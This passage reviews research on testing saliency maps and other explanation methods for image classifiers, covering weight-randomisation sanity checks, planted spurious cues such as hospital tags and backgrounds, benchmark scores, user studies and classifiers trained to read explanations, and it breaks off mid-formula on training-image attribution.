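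The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so changing the weights changes the explanation. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps of the deep networks also changed. Guided Backpropagation gave the same map no matter how many layers were random, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps pixel by pixel.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depends on how the maps are compared. The rank correlation between two maps is 1 if the pixels have the same order of importance in both and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. When the signs of the scores were ignored, the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks were randomized. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the input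 image is visible in the maps. In MNIST, the background pixels are 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the gradient is, and even a random gradient leaves the silhouette of the digit.

Grad-CAM's success isn't clear-cut either. Its maps of the ImageNet network changed about as little as those of Guided Backpropagation when measured by structural similarity, which compares the local patterns of brightness in two images and equals 1 if they are identical.

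In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than chance on new images. They compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the real labels. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially, and Grad-CAM's were more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation's maps differed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, which would look plausible to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled.

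To see how a random network can produce a sensible-looking heatmap, consider a network with a single 3 × 3 filter w. It applies the filter everywhere in the image, passes the responses through a ReLU and adds them up to get an output l. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1

where a is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform part of the image all nine values of a agree, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge they differ, and the edge appears in the map. Training plays no part in this. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no model at all, produces pictures strikingly similar to the maps of Guided Backpropagation.

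### Images with only one thing to highlight

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make the heatmaps for a trained network and a random network agree, even when the explanation method has no fault. An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background. A correct heatmap for the trained network highlights the digit, and a correct heatmap for the random network may highlight it too, because the image contains nothing else. Most ImageNet photographs also show a single centred object.

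They describe the problem as confounding. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the researcher explains. To separate the two influences, one should compare the trained and the random network over several tasks from which the same image could have come:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; M) is the heatmap of model M for image x, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and the last factor is the probability that the image belongs to task t. The 2018 test is the special case with only natural tasks.

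Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which a trained and a random network should get different heatmaps. In one, the network had to tell whether half of a digit was missing. In another, some digit images also contained a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted the digit for one network and the shape for the other, and both methods' maps clearly differed from those for a random network.

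Their last experiment compares a pretrained network with its fine-tuned version. They put two small photographs in one image, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned an ImageNet network to name whichever photograph belonged to a fixed group of five classes. It reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples shown, the two explanation methods highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network, but they highlighted both photographs for the pretrained network and for a random one. Guided Backpropagation can therefore sometimes reflect what fine-tuning has changed.

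This evidence consists of example heatmaps for two methods, with no numerical comparison. The revised criterion is also easy to satisfy, since a method normally passes if its heatmaps differ on any of the tasks. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that the criterion may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. They still accept that a method is useless for explaining a model if its heatmaps don't depend on that model.

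Researchers still use weight randomisation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image classifier and reports large changes in the heatmaps. A correct heatmap must depend on the model's weights, but a heatmap that depends on them can still be wrong. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) studied 11 image classifiers and found that pretraining made explanations depend more on the learned weights but didn't consistently make them agree better with the regions people had marked as relevant.

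### Debugging tests

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tried a wider range of known faults. To create a spurious cue, they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When shown these backgrounds without animals, the network trained on the images still predicted the matching animal 97% of the time, so it had learned to use the background.

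They compared the heatmaps of 15 methods with an ideal mask that gives all the importance to the background. The structural similarity was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the methods, and below 0.08 for the other two, VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad. With a more lenient mask, which weights the background by its heatmap when no animal is present, all the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and VarGrad rose from 0.075 to the highest score. Methods seem to score well with the lenient mask mainly by treating the background alike with and without an animal.

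Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can identify this spurious background. However, they did not compare these heatmaps with those of a matched clean model, so a method that highlights every background would also do well. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.58 and 0.82 on the two masks, close to the plain gradient's 0.62 and 0.83, although the randomisation test sharply separates the two methods. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) later followed Adebayo and colleagues in building a network with a known spurious correlation. It used this network to check whether its faithfulness tests lead users to a method that reveals the cue.

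The test for wrong labels uses a pair of models. One network was trained on an image with the correct label and the other on the same image with the wrong label, in a dataset where 10% of the labels were wrong. The structural similarity of their heatmaps for that image was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods. The methods seem to have missed the difference between the networks, but it is unclear how large that difference was. The network's training accuracy was 93.2%. If that figure counts matching a wrong label as correct, the network had memorised at least 32% of the wrong labels, because a network that ignored them all could score at most 90%. It may have memorised them without changing which parts of the image it used.

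They also repeated the weight randomisation on VGG-16, another ImageNet network. The methods that failed were Guided Backpropagation and several others that modify the backward pass and keep mainly positive contributions. Their heatmaps did not depend on the weights of the higher layers. A 2019 proof cited in the paper shows that the calculation in such methods converges to a rank-1 matrix. A rank-1 matrix turns every input into a multiple of the same vector, so the heatmap has the same pattern whatever signal comes down from the higher layers. This is compatible with the espresso example if fine-tuning changed the lower layers too.

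The final test compared heatmaps for Fashion-MNIST images from a network trained on that dataset with heatmaps from networks trained on other data. For the plain gradient, the structural similarity between the heatmaps of the Fashion-MNIST network and the MNIST network was 0.70, but the rank correlation was 0.001. The maps looked alike but ranked the pixels in unrelated ways. For Guided Backpropagation, the structural similarity was 0.81 and the rank correlation was 0.51. A person who compares heatmaps by eye may therefore miss a difference that the rank correlation clearly shows.

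### Ten objects in ten scenes

Yang and Kim built a benchmark in which both networks in a pair are trained and each image contains two things an explanation could highlight, an object and a scene. They cut out objects of ten kinds, such as dogs, birds and backpacks, and pasted them into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and corn fields. They removed scenes that already contained one of the ten kinds of object. The pasted object takes up between a third and a half of the scene and is placed at random. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 images, so the kind of object does not help predict the kind of scene.

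Two ResNet-50 networks started from the same ImageNet checkpoint, and fine-tuning changed all their layers. The object network learned the object labels and the scene network learned the scene labels. Both saw the same 100,000-image dataset, with 90% of it for training, so the labels are the only planned difference between them. The verification test removes either the object or the scene:

| Test images | Object network's accuracy | Scene network's accuracy |
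|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |

With ten classes, random guessing gives 10% accuracy. Each network therefore depends completely on one part of the image and does slightly better without the other. Few pairs of trained networks differ so clearly.

To measure whether the heatmaps reflect it, Yang and Kim keep only the positive scores and rescale each heatmap to run from 0 to 1. They then average it over the pixels of the object:

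g(f, x) = average heatmap value inside the object, for network f and image x

The concept attribution G(f) is the average of g over all the images that the network classifies correctly. The model contrast score is the difference between two networks:

MCS = G(f₁) − G(f₂)

where the object should matter more to f₁ than to f₂. Suppose a method gives the object an average of 0.6 in the object network and 0.2 in the scene network. Its contrast score is 0.4. A useless method that gives every pixel 0 gets 0 − 0 = 0, so it can't do well by calling everything unimportant. An edge detector that gives the object 0.5 in both networks also gets 0.

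The subtraction doesn't make all methods comparable. A method with sparse heatmaps might give the object 0.06 in one model and 0.02 in the other. The ratio is the same as for 0.6 and 0.2, but the contrast score is 0.04 instead of 0.4. This gives Grad-CAM's broad patches an advantage over the plain gradient's speckled maps. TCAV has no heatmap, so its contrast score is the difference between two TCAV scores, each of which is a share of images.

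TCAV had the highest contrast score, followed by Grad-CAM and then SmoothGrad, which improved on the plain gradient. The results held when Yang and Kim changed the size and position of the objects. Guided Backpropagation tended to give similar scores even though the importance changed. This matters for the dispute over weight randomisation because the images meet Yona and Greenfeld's main demand, which is that they contain something irrelevant that a heatmap could wrongly highlight.

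### A dog in more and more scenes

The graded series consists of ten scene classifiers. The first was trained with dogs in one scene class, the second with dogs in two, and so on up to ten, so dogs become less informative about the scene class with each network. Yang and Kim verified this change using bamboo forests, the only class that contained dogs in the training data of all ten networks.

| Scene classes with dogs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
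|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without dog (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Loss of accuracy (points) | 19 | 21 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 14 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The networks change abruptly even though the training data change gradually. Removing the dog lowers accuracy by 14 to 21 points in the first six networks and hardly at all in the last four. The seventh to ninth networks could still have used the dog, since every bamboo forest in their training data contained one, but they evidently relied on the scene. The verification covers only one of the ten classes.

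Yang and Kim computed each network's contrast score against the tenth network, for which the dog carries no information, and correlated these scores with the losses of accuracy. TCAV had the highest correlation, with Grad-CAM close behind. Unlike the contrast score itself, a correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the heatmaps, so this result supports their lead and can't be explained by sparse maps. The other methods' results changed much less along the series. Guided Backpropagation's hardly changed, and the edges of the dog remained visible in all ten heatmaps. However, the losses form two groups, so a method can correlate well by separating the first six networks from the last four. The series therefore provides little evidence about whether a method can distinguish a cue with moderate influence from one with strong influence.

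Two further measures in the benchmark use a single network. One, the input dependence rate, is the share of images for which a method gives the region under the pasted object a lower score when the object is present than when it is absent. A method should do this because the scene network does better without the object. Random regions give a rate of about 50%, and Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the highest rates.

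To measure the input independence rate, Yang and Kim adjust the pixels of a dog picture until adding it to an image barely changes the network's outputs. In one example, the outputs changed by 0.2, compared with a total size of 31.9. The dog is still clearly visible. A good method should give the region where the dog is added about the same score with and without it. For most methods, the score changed by more than 10% in over 80% of the images. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions. Methods that multiply by the input are especially vulnerable, because the dog is part of the input whether or not it affects the network's outputs.

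The plain gradient thus does well on both single-network measures, since it seldom gives the irrelevant dog too much importance. Its contrast score is low because its explanations differ little between a network that relies on the object and one that doesn't.

### Cats and dogs with edited fur

Penzel and Denzler study fur colour, a cue that occupies the same pixels as the animal being classified. They used a language model that accepts images to sort cat and dog photographs by fur colour, then trained two biased networks on selections of these photographs and an unbiased network on all of them. The biased selections have about 3,900 and 4,100 training images, roughly half of the 8,000 in the full set, so the unbiased network is not an exact match for the biased ones apart from the bias.

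| Training data | Accuracy on all photographs | Accuracy on dark cats and light dogs | Accuracy on light cats and dark dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 90.71% | 92.52% | 89.22% |
| Dark cats and light dogs | 69.40% | 93.92% | 45.78% |
| Light cats and dark dogs | 70.93% | 48.45% | 92.75% |

The biased networks lose more than 44 points when the colours are reversed, but they don't rely on colour alone. A network that did would get almost every photograph in the reversed set wrong, and these networks still get nearly half right. They must use shape in many cases, unless the sorting by colour was often wrong.

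To explain a prediction for one photograph, Penzel and Denzler edit the property they are interested in and observe the output. An image-editing model receives an instruction such as "change the fur color to black", and a setting controls how strongly it follows the instruction. Raising this setting step by step gives a series of pictures in which a light dog gradually turns dark. The score, called the expected property gradient magnitude, is the average size of the change in the output per step:

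E[|∇F|] ≈ (1/n) Σ |∇F(Iₓ)|

where n is the number of pictures, F(Iₓ) is the network's output for the picture at step x, and differences between neighbouring pictures provide the gradient. A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by one percentage point per step on average. To check that a score isn't just noise, they shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times and compare the results with the real one.

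The main example is a light-furred dog:

| Training data | Score for fur colour | Does the prediction flip? | Score for background |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 0.0099 | no | 0.00060 |
| Dark cats and light dogs | 0.0109 | yes | 0.00006 |
| Light cats and dark dogs | 0.0110 | yes | 0.00013 |

The score for fur colour barely distinguishes the networks, because it is only about 10% higher for the biased ones and all the scores are statistically significant, including those for the background. The networks differ more clearly in how their predictions change. As the fur darkens, both biased networks switch to the other animal, while the unbiased network continues to predict "dog".

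The unbiased network probably scored as high as 0.0099 because its output moved back and forth. The series has about 92 pictures, so an output that moves steadily from 0 to 1 changes by about 0.011 per step, which matches the scores of the biased networks. The unbiased network's output never crosses 0.5, so steady movement could have given it at most half that score. The score counts all movement, including movement that cancels out, so it makes an unstable output look like strong reliance on colour.

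Averaging over photographs should reduce such fluctuations, and the networks are easier to tell apart when Penzel and Denzler average the outputs for ten photographs before computing the score. For light dogs, the score is 0.0060 for the unbiased network, compared with 0.0086 and 0.0089 for the biased ones. For dark cats, it is 0.0064 for the unbiased network, compared with 0.0121 and 0.0108 for the biased ones.

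The paper compared these results with six feature attribution methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP (which also hides patches of the image), Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Guided Grad-CAM and a method that slides a grey square across the picture. Many of the heatmaps highlighted the dog's head. LIME marked the head as evidence for "cat" or "dog" in line with each network's bias, and its colours flipped when the fur was edited to black. But from the heatmaps for the original photograph alone, it was hard to tell the biased networks from the unbiased one, or to decide whether the fur, ears or head shape was responsible.

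A method that searches the activations for concepts gave only hints of the fur-colour bias. For the network trained on dark cats, the most important concept for the class "cat" was described as "vehicles", and words such as "black" and "darkness" appeared further down the list. For the network trained on light cats, the words included "beige" and "white". Someone who already suspects fur colour could recognise the bias in these lists, but "vehicles" would puzzle anyone else. Three statistical tests of whether the networks' outputs depend on fur colour disagreed, with one finding a dependence in every network and another finding none.

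The property gradient has an advantage in this comparison because it works almost like a verification test. It changes the cue and measures the effect on the output, so it should detect a real difference whenever the edit changes only that cue. But the user has to name the property in advance, and edits can go wrong. When Penzel and Denzler asked for a different background, the editing model sometimes changed the animal instead.

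The study of moles and melanomas pastes colourful patches into ten melanoma images instead of using the editing model, with five different patches for each image. It also compares the altered model with each of two other models that could complete the pair.

| Architecture | Fine-tuned on images without patches | Fine-tuned on biased images | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.00061 | 0.00531 | 0.00062 |
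| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00018 | 0.00495 | 0.00066 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.00519 | 0.00081 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00016 | 0.00208 | 0.00129 |

Here the score clearly distinguishes the biased networks. The choice of comparison model matters most for ViT-B/16, whose biased version scores 13 times as high as the matched clean model but only 1.6 times as high as the ImageNet-pretrained network. Fine-tuning on clean images reduced the response to the patches in all four architectures, though only marginally in ResNet18, so a comparison with the pretrained network alone would have understated the bias's effect.

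Two networks that differ in general may also behave alike on a particular image. Penzel and Denzler trained eight architectures to tell young from old faces, once from ImageNet weights and once from random weights. For one photograph of a young person, the pretrained version of every architecture responded more strongly to greying hair. For a second photograph, hardly any of the networks responded. A heatmap that did not highlight the hair in the second photograph would be correct, even though hair colour influences the same networks on other images.

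### Large cues in known places

The cues in these experiments are large. A pasted object fills at least a third of the scene, a sky or a bamboo forest fills the whole background, and fur covers most of the animal. Yang and Kim describe their benchmark as an easy test. A method that fails it will probably fail in harder cases, but one that passes may still be wrong about real photographs. Guided Backpropagation's poor result is therefore more informative than Grad-CAM's good one.

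Small regions may be much harder for explanation methods to find. In chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, the areas that Cedro and Chlebus used as the correct regions cover 1.4% of the image on average. They selected the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the marked area contains, and measured what share fell inside it. The share was between about 1% and 3% for all networks and methods, and choosing pixels at random would give about 1.4%. Yet most of the networks classified the X-rays fairly well. Either the heatmaps were wrong or the networks used something outside the marked areas, and nobody can tell which without a pair of models that differ in a known way. Coarse methods such as Grad-CAM might do worse with a small planted cue than with a dog that fills a third of the picture.

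Location is also enough to distinguish an object network from a scene network, but not a network that uses fur colour from one that uses shape. TCAV could in principle handle colour, but Yang and Kim tested it on an object, the dog.

In all these tests, the researcher knows the cue before looking at any explanation. The contrast score averages the heatmap over the object's pixels, and the property gradient requires an instruction that names the fur. A method can give the dog a higher score in one network than in another even when the dog is just one of several bright areas in both heatmaps. An engineer who doesn't know about the hospital tag has only one network's heatmap and no mask showing where to measure.

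## Detecting a spurious cue that the user has not been told about

An engineer who suspects the hospital tag can compute a heatmap for a tagged radiograph, using the class she thinks the tag favours, and check whether the heatmap highlights the tag. If she doesn't suspect the tag, she has to pick a tagged image and that class by chance. Suppose one radiograph in a hundred has the tag and she inspects 20. The chance that none of them has it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A heatmap of an untagged radiograph has no tag to highlight, so it may highlight sensible parts of the knee even if the model relies on the tag in other images.

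Other kinds of explanation depend on similar luck. TCAV tests only the concepts that the user supplies, and an engineer who has never thought about hospital tags won't collect examples of them. Influence ranking can rank tagged training images highest if the test image has a tag too, but she would still have to notice what the images have in common. In their 2022 study of unknown cues, Adebayo and colleagues address a conflict in earlier research. Researchers who knew what to look for had used explanations to expose spurious cues in demonstrations, but practitioners often failed to find such cues with the same kinds of explanation.

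### Normal and spurious models in three tasks

Adebayo and colleagues planted the hospital tag, the vertical stripes and the background blur in three tasks: sorting hand radiographs by stage of development, grading knee arthritis from 0 to 4, and telling ten dog breeds apart. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but the researchers class the blur as non-visible. They use the spurious score to separate the networks into spurious models, which rely on a planted cue, and normal models, which rely on none of the three. For each condition, they trained five networks from different random starts and averaged the results.

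One of the three measures used to compare heatmaps is known-signal detection. It is the similarity between a spurious model's heatmap for an image with the cue and an ideal heatmap that highlights only the cue, and it should be high.

The cause-for-concern measure is how similar two heatmaps are for the same image without the spurious cue, one from a model that relies on the cue and one from a normal model. This simulates the situation of a user who doesn't know about the cue and sees only images without it. If the two heatmaps look alike, the user can't tell from them that the first model relies on the cue.

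The false alarm measure is the similarity between the two models' heatmaps for the same image containing the cue. It should be low, because only one model, the spurious one, relies on the cue. A high value is ambiguous, because it can mean that both heatmaps highlight the cue or that neither does. A variant therefore compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal heatmap for the spurious model.

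All these comparisons use the structural similarity index (SSIM). For two small windows at the same position in two images, it is

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d))

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the windows' mean brightness, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, σ₁₂ their covariance, and c and d small constants that keep the division stable. The index for whole images is the average over all windows. Adebayo and colleagues regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They base this on the very low scores of unrelated images: below 0.00023 for random noise and below 0.005 for natural images.

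The results for hand radiographs with the tag as the cue are:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal model against the tag-only heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlight the tag when a model that relies on the tag receives a tagged image, with detection values from 0.65 to 0.81. But the heatmaps of models that ignore the tag also resemble the tag-only heatmap, with values from 0.46 to 0.61. An engineer who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the network relies on it.

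The difference between these two rows shows how well a method separates the models. The spurious models score higher by 0.09 to 0.21 for hands and by 0.01 to 0.13 for knees. For dogs, the difference ranges from −0.05 to 0.07. With the plain gradient, dog classifiers that ignore the tag produce heatmaps that match the tag-only heatmap better than those from classifiers that follow the tag.

Guided Backpropagation has the highest detection value in every task, but its heatmaps for normal models also come closest to the tag-only heatmap. That fits its tendency to trace edges, because letters on a radiograph have many sharp edges. It still separates the models better than the other three methods do for knees and dogs, so its heatmaps reflect some of what the networks learned.

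The results for stripes are similar. For blur, known-signal detection falls to between 0.13 and 0.21 for hands and stays at or below 0.35 in the other tasks, so the heatmaps don't reveal the cue even when the researcher knows about it. Some doubt remains, because an appendix table for the hand models trained on blur gives values from 0.49 to 0.92 for what looks like the same comparison, labeled with an abbreviation that the paper doesn't define.

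### Does the difference on clean images come from the cue?

On clean hand radiographs, the gradient heatmaps of spurious and normal models have a similarity of only 0.37, which is weak on the study's scale. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients give similar values. At face value, these figures suggest that the heatmaps differ even when the tag is absent. Yet Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps give no sign of a tag the user doesn't know about. Only the similarity of 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation clearly supports that conclusion.

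A similarity of 0.37 could reflect the cue, or it could be typical of any two separately trained networks. Distinguishing these requires a seed baseline, which is the similarity between two normal models trained from different random starts. If the baseline were also about 0.37, the cue would have made no difference to the similarity. The paper reports no such baseline in its main text or appendix, although its five networks per condition would have been enough to compute one. The 0.37 is therefore not evidence that the gradient detects an unknown cue.

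Other figures in the study suggest that much of the difference has another source. The two kinds of model behave most differently when the tag is present, so if heatmap similarity reflected their reliance on the tag, it should fall when the researchers add the tag. Instead, the similarity of the gradient heatmaps for hands rises from 0.37 to 0.51, and similarity rises in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and method. This is probably because both models' heatmaps highlight the tag's sharp outline, which gives them a bright area in common, while the speckle on clean images varies from network to network.

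A high value wouldn't always mean the method is at fault either. The tag identifies only one of the five classes, so a spurious model still has to tell the other four apart by the bones. If it does this in the same way as a normal model, correct heatmaps for the two models should be similar on a clean radiograph from one of those four classes.

Measuring cause for concern requires a normal model for comparison, which the engineer doesn't have. Even if another network would produce a different heatmap, she can't tell from the heatmap alone that something is wrong with her network.

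### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV with parts of the hand that radiologists inspect to judge bone age, such as the finger joints and the wrist, and with examples of the planted cues. When they tested for the tag or the stripes explicitly, the scores showed that the spurious models relied on them, but the scores for blur did not show this reliance. The scores for normal models showed no reliance on the cues, so TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

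A statistical test could not distinguish spurious models from normal ones by their scores on the anatomical concepts alone. That doesn't prove the scores were the same, but it gives a user no reason to suspect a tag. The researchers also considered an automatic method that cuts images into segments and uses them as concepts, so the user would not have to name the cue. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

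Influence ranking could lead a user who overlooks the cue to trust a spurious model more than a normal one. When the test image has the cue, the top-ranked training images for the spurious model include more images with the cue than those for the normal model. They also more often belong to the test image's class, presumably because all the training images with the cue come from one class. Rankings with more of this agreement in class score better on a common check.

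### A study with 200 participants

To see what people make of such explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to assess dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and told the others nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influence rankings or only the model's predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

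| Participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who knew about possible cues and saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious model, giving it a median rating of 2. Participants who did not know about possible cues gave it a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale, with every kind of explanation.

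The spurious model's median rating of 3 is still lower than the 4 from participants who saw only predictions, and the paper marks the results for all three explanations as statistically significant, so the explanations did affect the ratings. With influence rankings, however, the normal model also received a 3, which suggests general caution more than detection of the cue. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model stayed at 4, a slight sign that participants could tell the models apart. But a one-point difference between medians is weak evidence, and among participants who knew about cues but saw no explanations, the spurious model had the higher median.

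These ratings would be easier to interpret if the study had included a group that saw meaningless explanations. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an experiment that had such a group. Participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a model. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. An effect on people's decisions therefore doesn't show that they used what the explanation revealed about the model.

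### Training a classifier to read the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replace the human reader with a classifier trained to decide whether an explanation came from a spurious or a clean model. The explanations contain information that helps with this decision if and only if some classifier can do better than guessing, whether or not people can see that information.

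For each cue, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 spurious and 100 clean image classifiers from different random starts. They trained the reader on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations that the remaining 30 of each kind produced for new images. The Explainer Divergence Score is the reader's accuracy on this test, where 50% is chance.

The score has a basis in information theory. With equal numbers of both kinds of model, the lowest average loss that any reader can reach, measured in bits, is

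loss = 1 − D(P, Q)

where P and Q are the distributions of explanations from clean and spurious models, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. D is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap. The loss could therefore measure the information in heatmaps, concepts and training examples on one scale. In practice the readers were often too far from ideal for the formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

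The experiments covered Integrated Gradients and two other methods, one that ranks influential training images and one that extracts concepts from a model's activations. The models classified shapes in two artificial datasets, dSprites (flat shapes such as hearts and ovals) and 3dshapes (rendered solid objects). The cue was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image. Each cell below gives the reader's accuracy on all images, followed by its accuracy on cue-free images from classes that never had the cue.

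| Dataset and cue | Heatmaps (%) | Influential images (%) | Concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9 / 59.0 | 88.7 / 86.0 | 71.5 / 57.8 |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1 / 68.9 | 88.1 / 82.9 | 70.7 / 59.6 |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7 / 61.0 | 79.5 / 70.7 | 74.4 / 65.2 |
| 3dshapes, square | 100 / 100 | 67.5 / 61.5 | 59.5 / 56.2 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6 / 99.7 | 86.7 / 84.4 | 72.0 / 63.6 |
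| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7 / 98.4 | 70.3 / 64.5 | 56.9 / 56.6 |

Every figure is above chance. For 3dshapes, the reader could almost always tell from a heatmap whether a model was spurious, even when the image had no cue and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues note that a person would see nothing obviously wrong with these heatmaps.

This experiment includes the control that the 0.37 figure lacked. The reader judges models it has not seen before, all trained from different random starts. If spurious and clean models differed only as any two training runs do, the reader would be right half the time. Its accuracy is higher, so on these simple datasets, explanations of clean images differ systematically between the two kinds of model. It is still unknown whether this is also true for radiographs.

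Cardozo and colleagues also computed the SSIM measures, which disagreed with the reader's results. On clean images from 3dshapes, the heatmaps of spurious and clean models had a similarity of 0.81 to 0.85. That makes them nearly indistinguishable by the scale above, yet the reader hardly ever confused them. The researchers also tested artificial "explanations" made of pure noise. The reader's accuracy was 51%, as it should be, but the SSIM scores were 0.965 for known-signal detection and 0.996 for cause for concern.

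Those values are hard to reconcile with the score of almost 0 that Adebayo and colleagues found for random noise. The constants in the SSIM formula may explain the discrepancy. Suppose two windows contain unrelated noise with the same mean and a covariance of 0, and d has its usual value of 0.0009 for brightness between 0 and 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, each variance is 0.09 and the index is 0.0009 / 0.1809, or about 0.005. With a standard deviation of 0.003, it is 0.0009 / 0.000918, or about 0.98. Unrelated heatmaps can thus score near 0 or near 1, depending on their contrast. A fixed scale from weak to high similarity is reliable only if all the heatmaps have comparable contrast.

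### Why the information may not help a person

The reader was trained on explanations from 140 models, with each model labelled as spurious or not, whereas the engineer has one model and no labelled examples. The reader also trained on models with the same cue it later had to detect, which the engineer may not know. These results don't show whether a reader trained on models that rely on squares would detect a model that relies on stripes.

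Even if the user correctly judges a model to be spurious, she still has to find out which cue it uses. Her verdict may not even establish that the model uses one. The spurious models were trained on images with the cue and the clean models on images without it, so she could be responding to some other effect of the altered data. Training clean models on images with randomly placed squares would help to rule this out.

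Guo and colleagues offer a way to measure the gap between the information in an explanation and its use. They treat the audit as a decision. A state s is unknown (was the model trained on biased data?), the auditor takes an action a (flag the model or not), and a utility u(a, s) rewards the right choice. An ideal auditor who sees a signal v, such as an explanation, and knows how often each signal occurs with each state achieves on average

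R = E[max over a of E[u(a, s) | v]]

The value of the signal is R minus the best result without any signal. If u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, R is the accuracy of a perfect reader. The Explainer Divergence Score approximates this accuracy with a trained classifier. The behavioural value is how much real decision-makers improve when they receive the explanation.

One demonstration used two language models, one trained on toxic internet comments and the other on non-toxic ones. For each test text, one of the two models, picked at random, wrote a continuation. The explanation came from a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 entries and listed the one to five most important entries, with a short description of each. A judge had to decide from the text, the continuation and these descriptions whether the model had been trained on toxic data.

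An ideal judge would gain from seeing up to three entries and nothing noticeable after that. With three, the explanation alone comes within about 4% of the full value available in the task. The actual judge improved much less:

| Entries shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

An ideal judge needs only three entries, so the gain from the fourth and fifth probably comes from better use of the same information, though most of it still goes unused.

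Another language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for human judges in this experiment and also wrote the descriptions. Its instructions were to look for signs of toxicity, so the experiment tested for a problem that was already suspected. An auditor without that hint would presumably do worse.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal agent who already has the input and the model's output, because the explanation is a function of the two. By this argument, explanations help people only by making information they already have easier to use. But the proof doesn't clearly apply to choosing between two models. Both could continue a text with the same words while their activations differ, and a sparse autoencoder could reveal something that the text and its continuation do not. Internal explanations are attractive for audits because of such cases.

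### Looking for the cue in the training images

If the test images lack the cue, the training images may still have it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, combine influence ranking with heatmaps to show which part of which training image affected a prediction. They first score each training image by

cos(∇L(training image), ∇L(test image))

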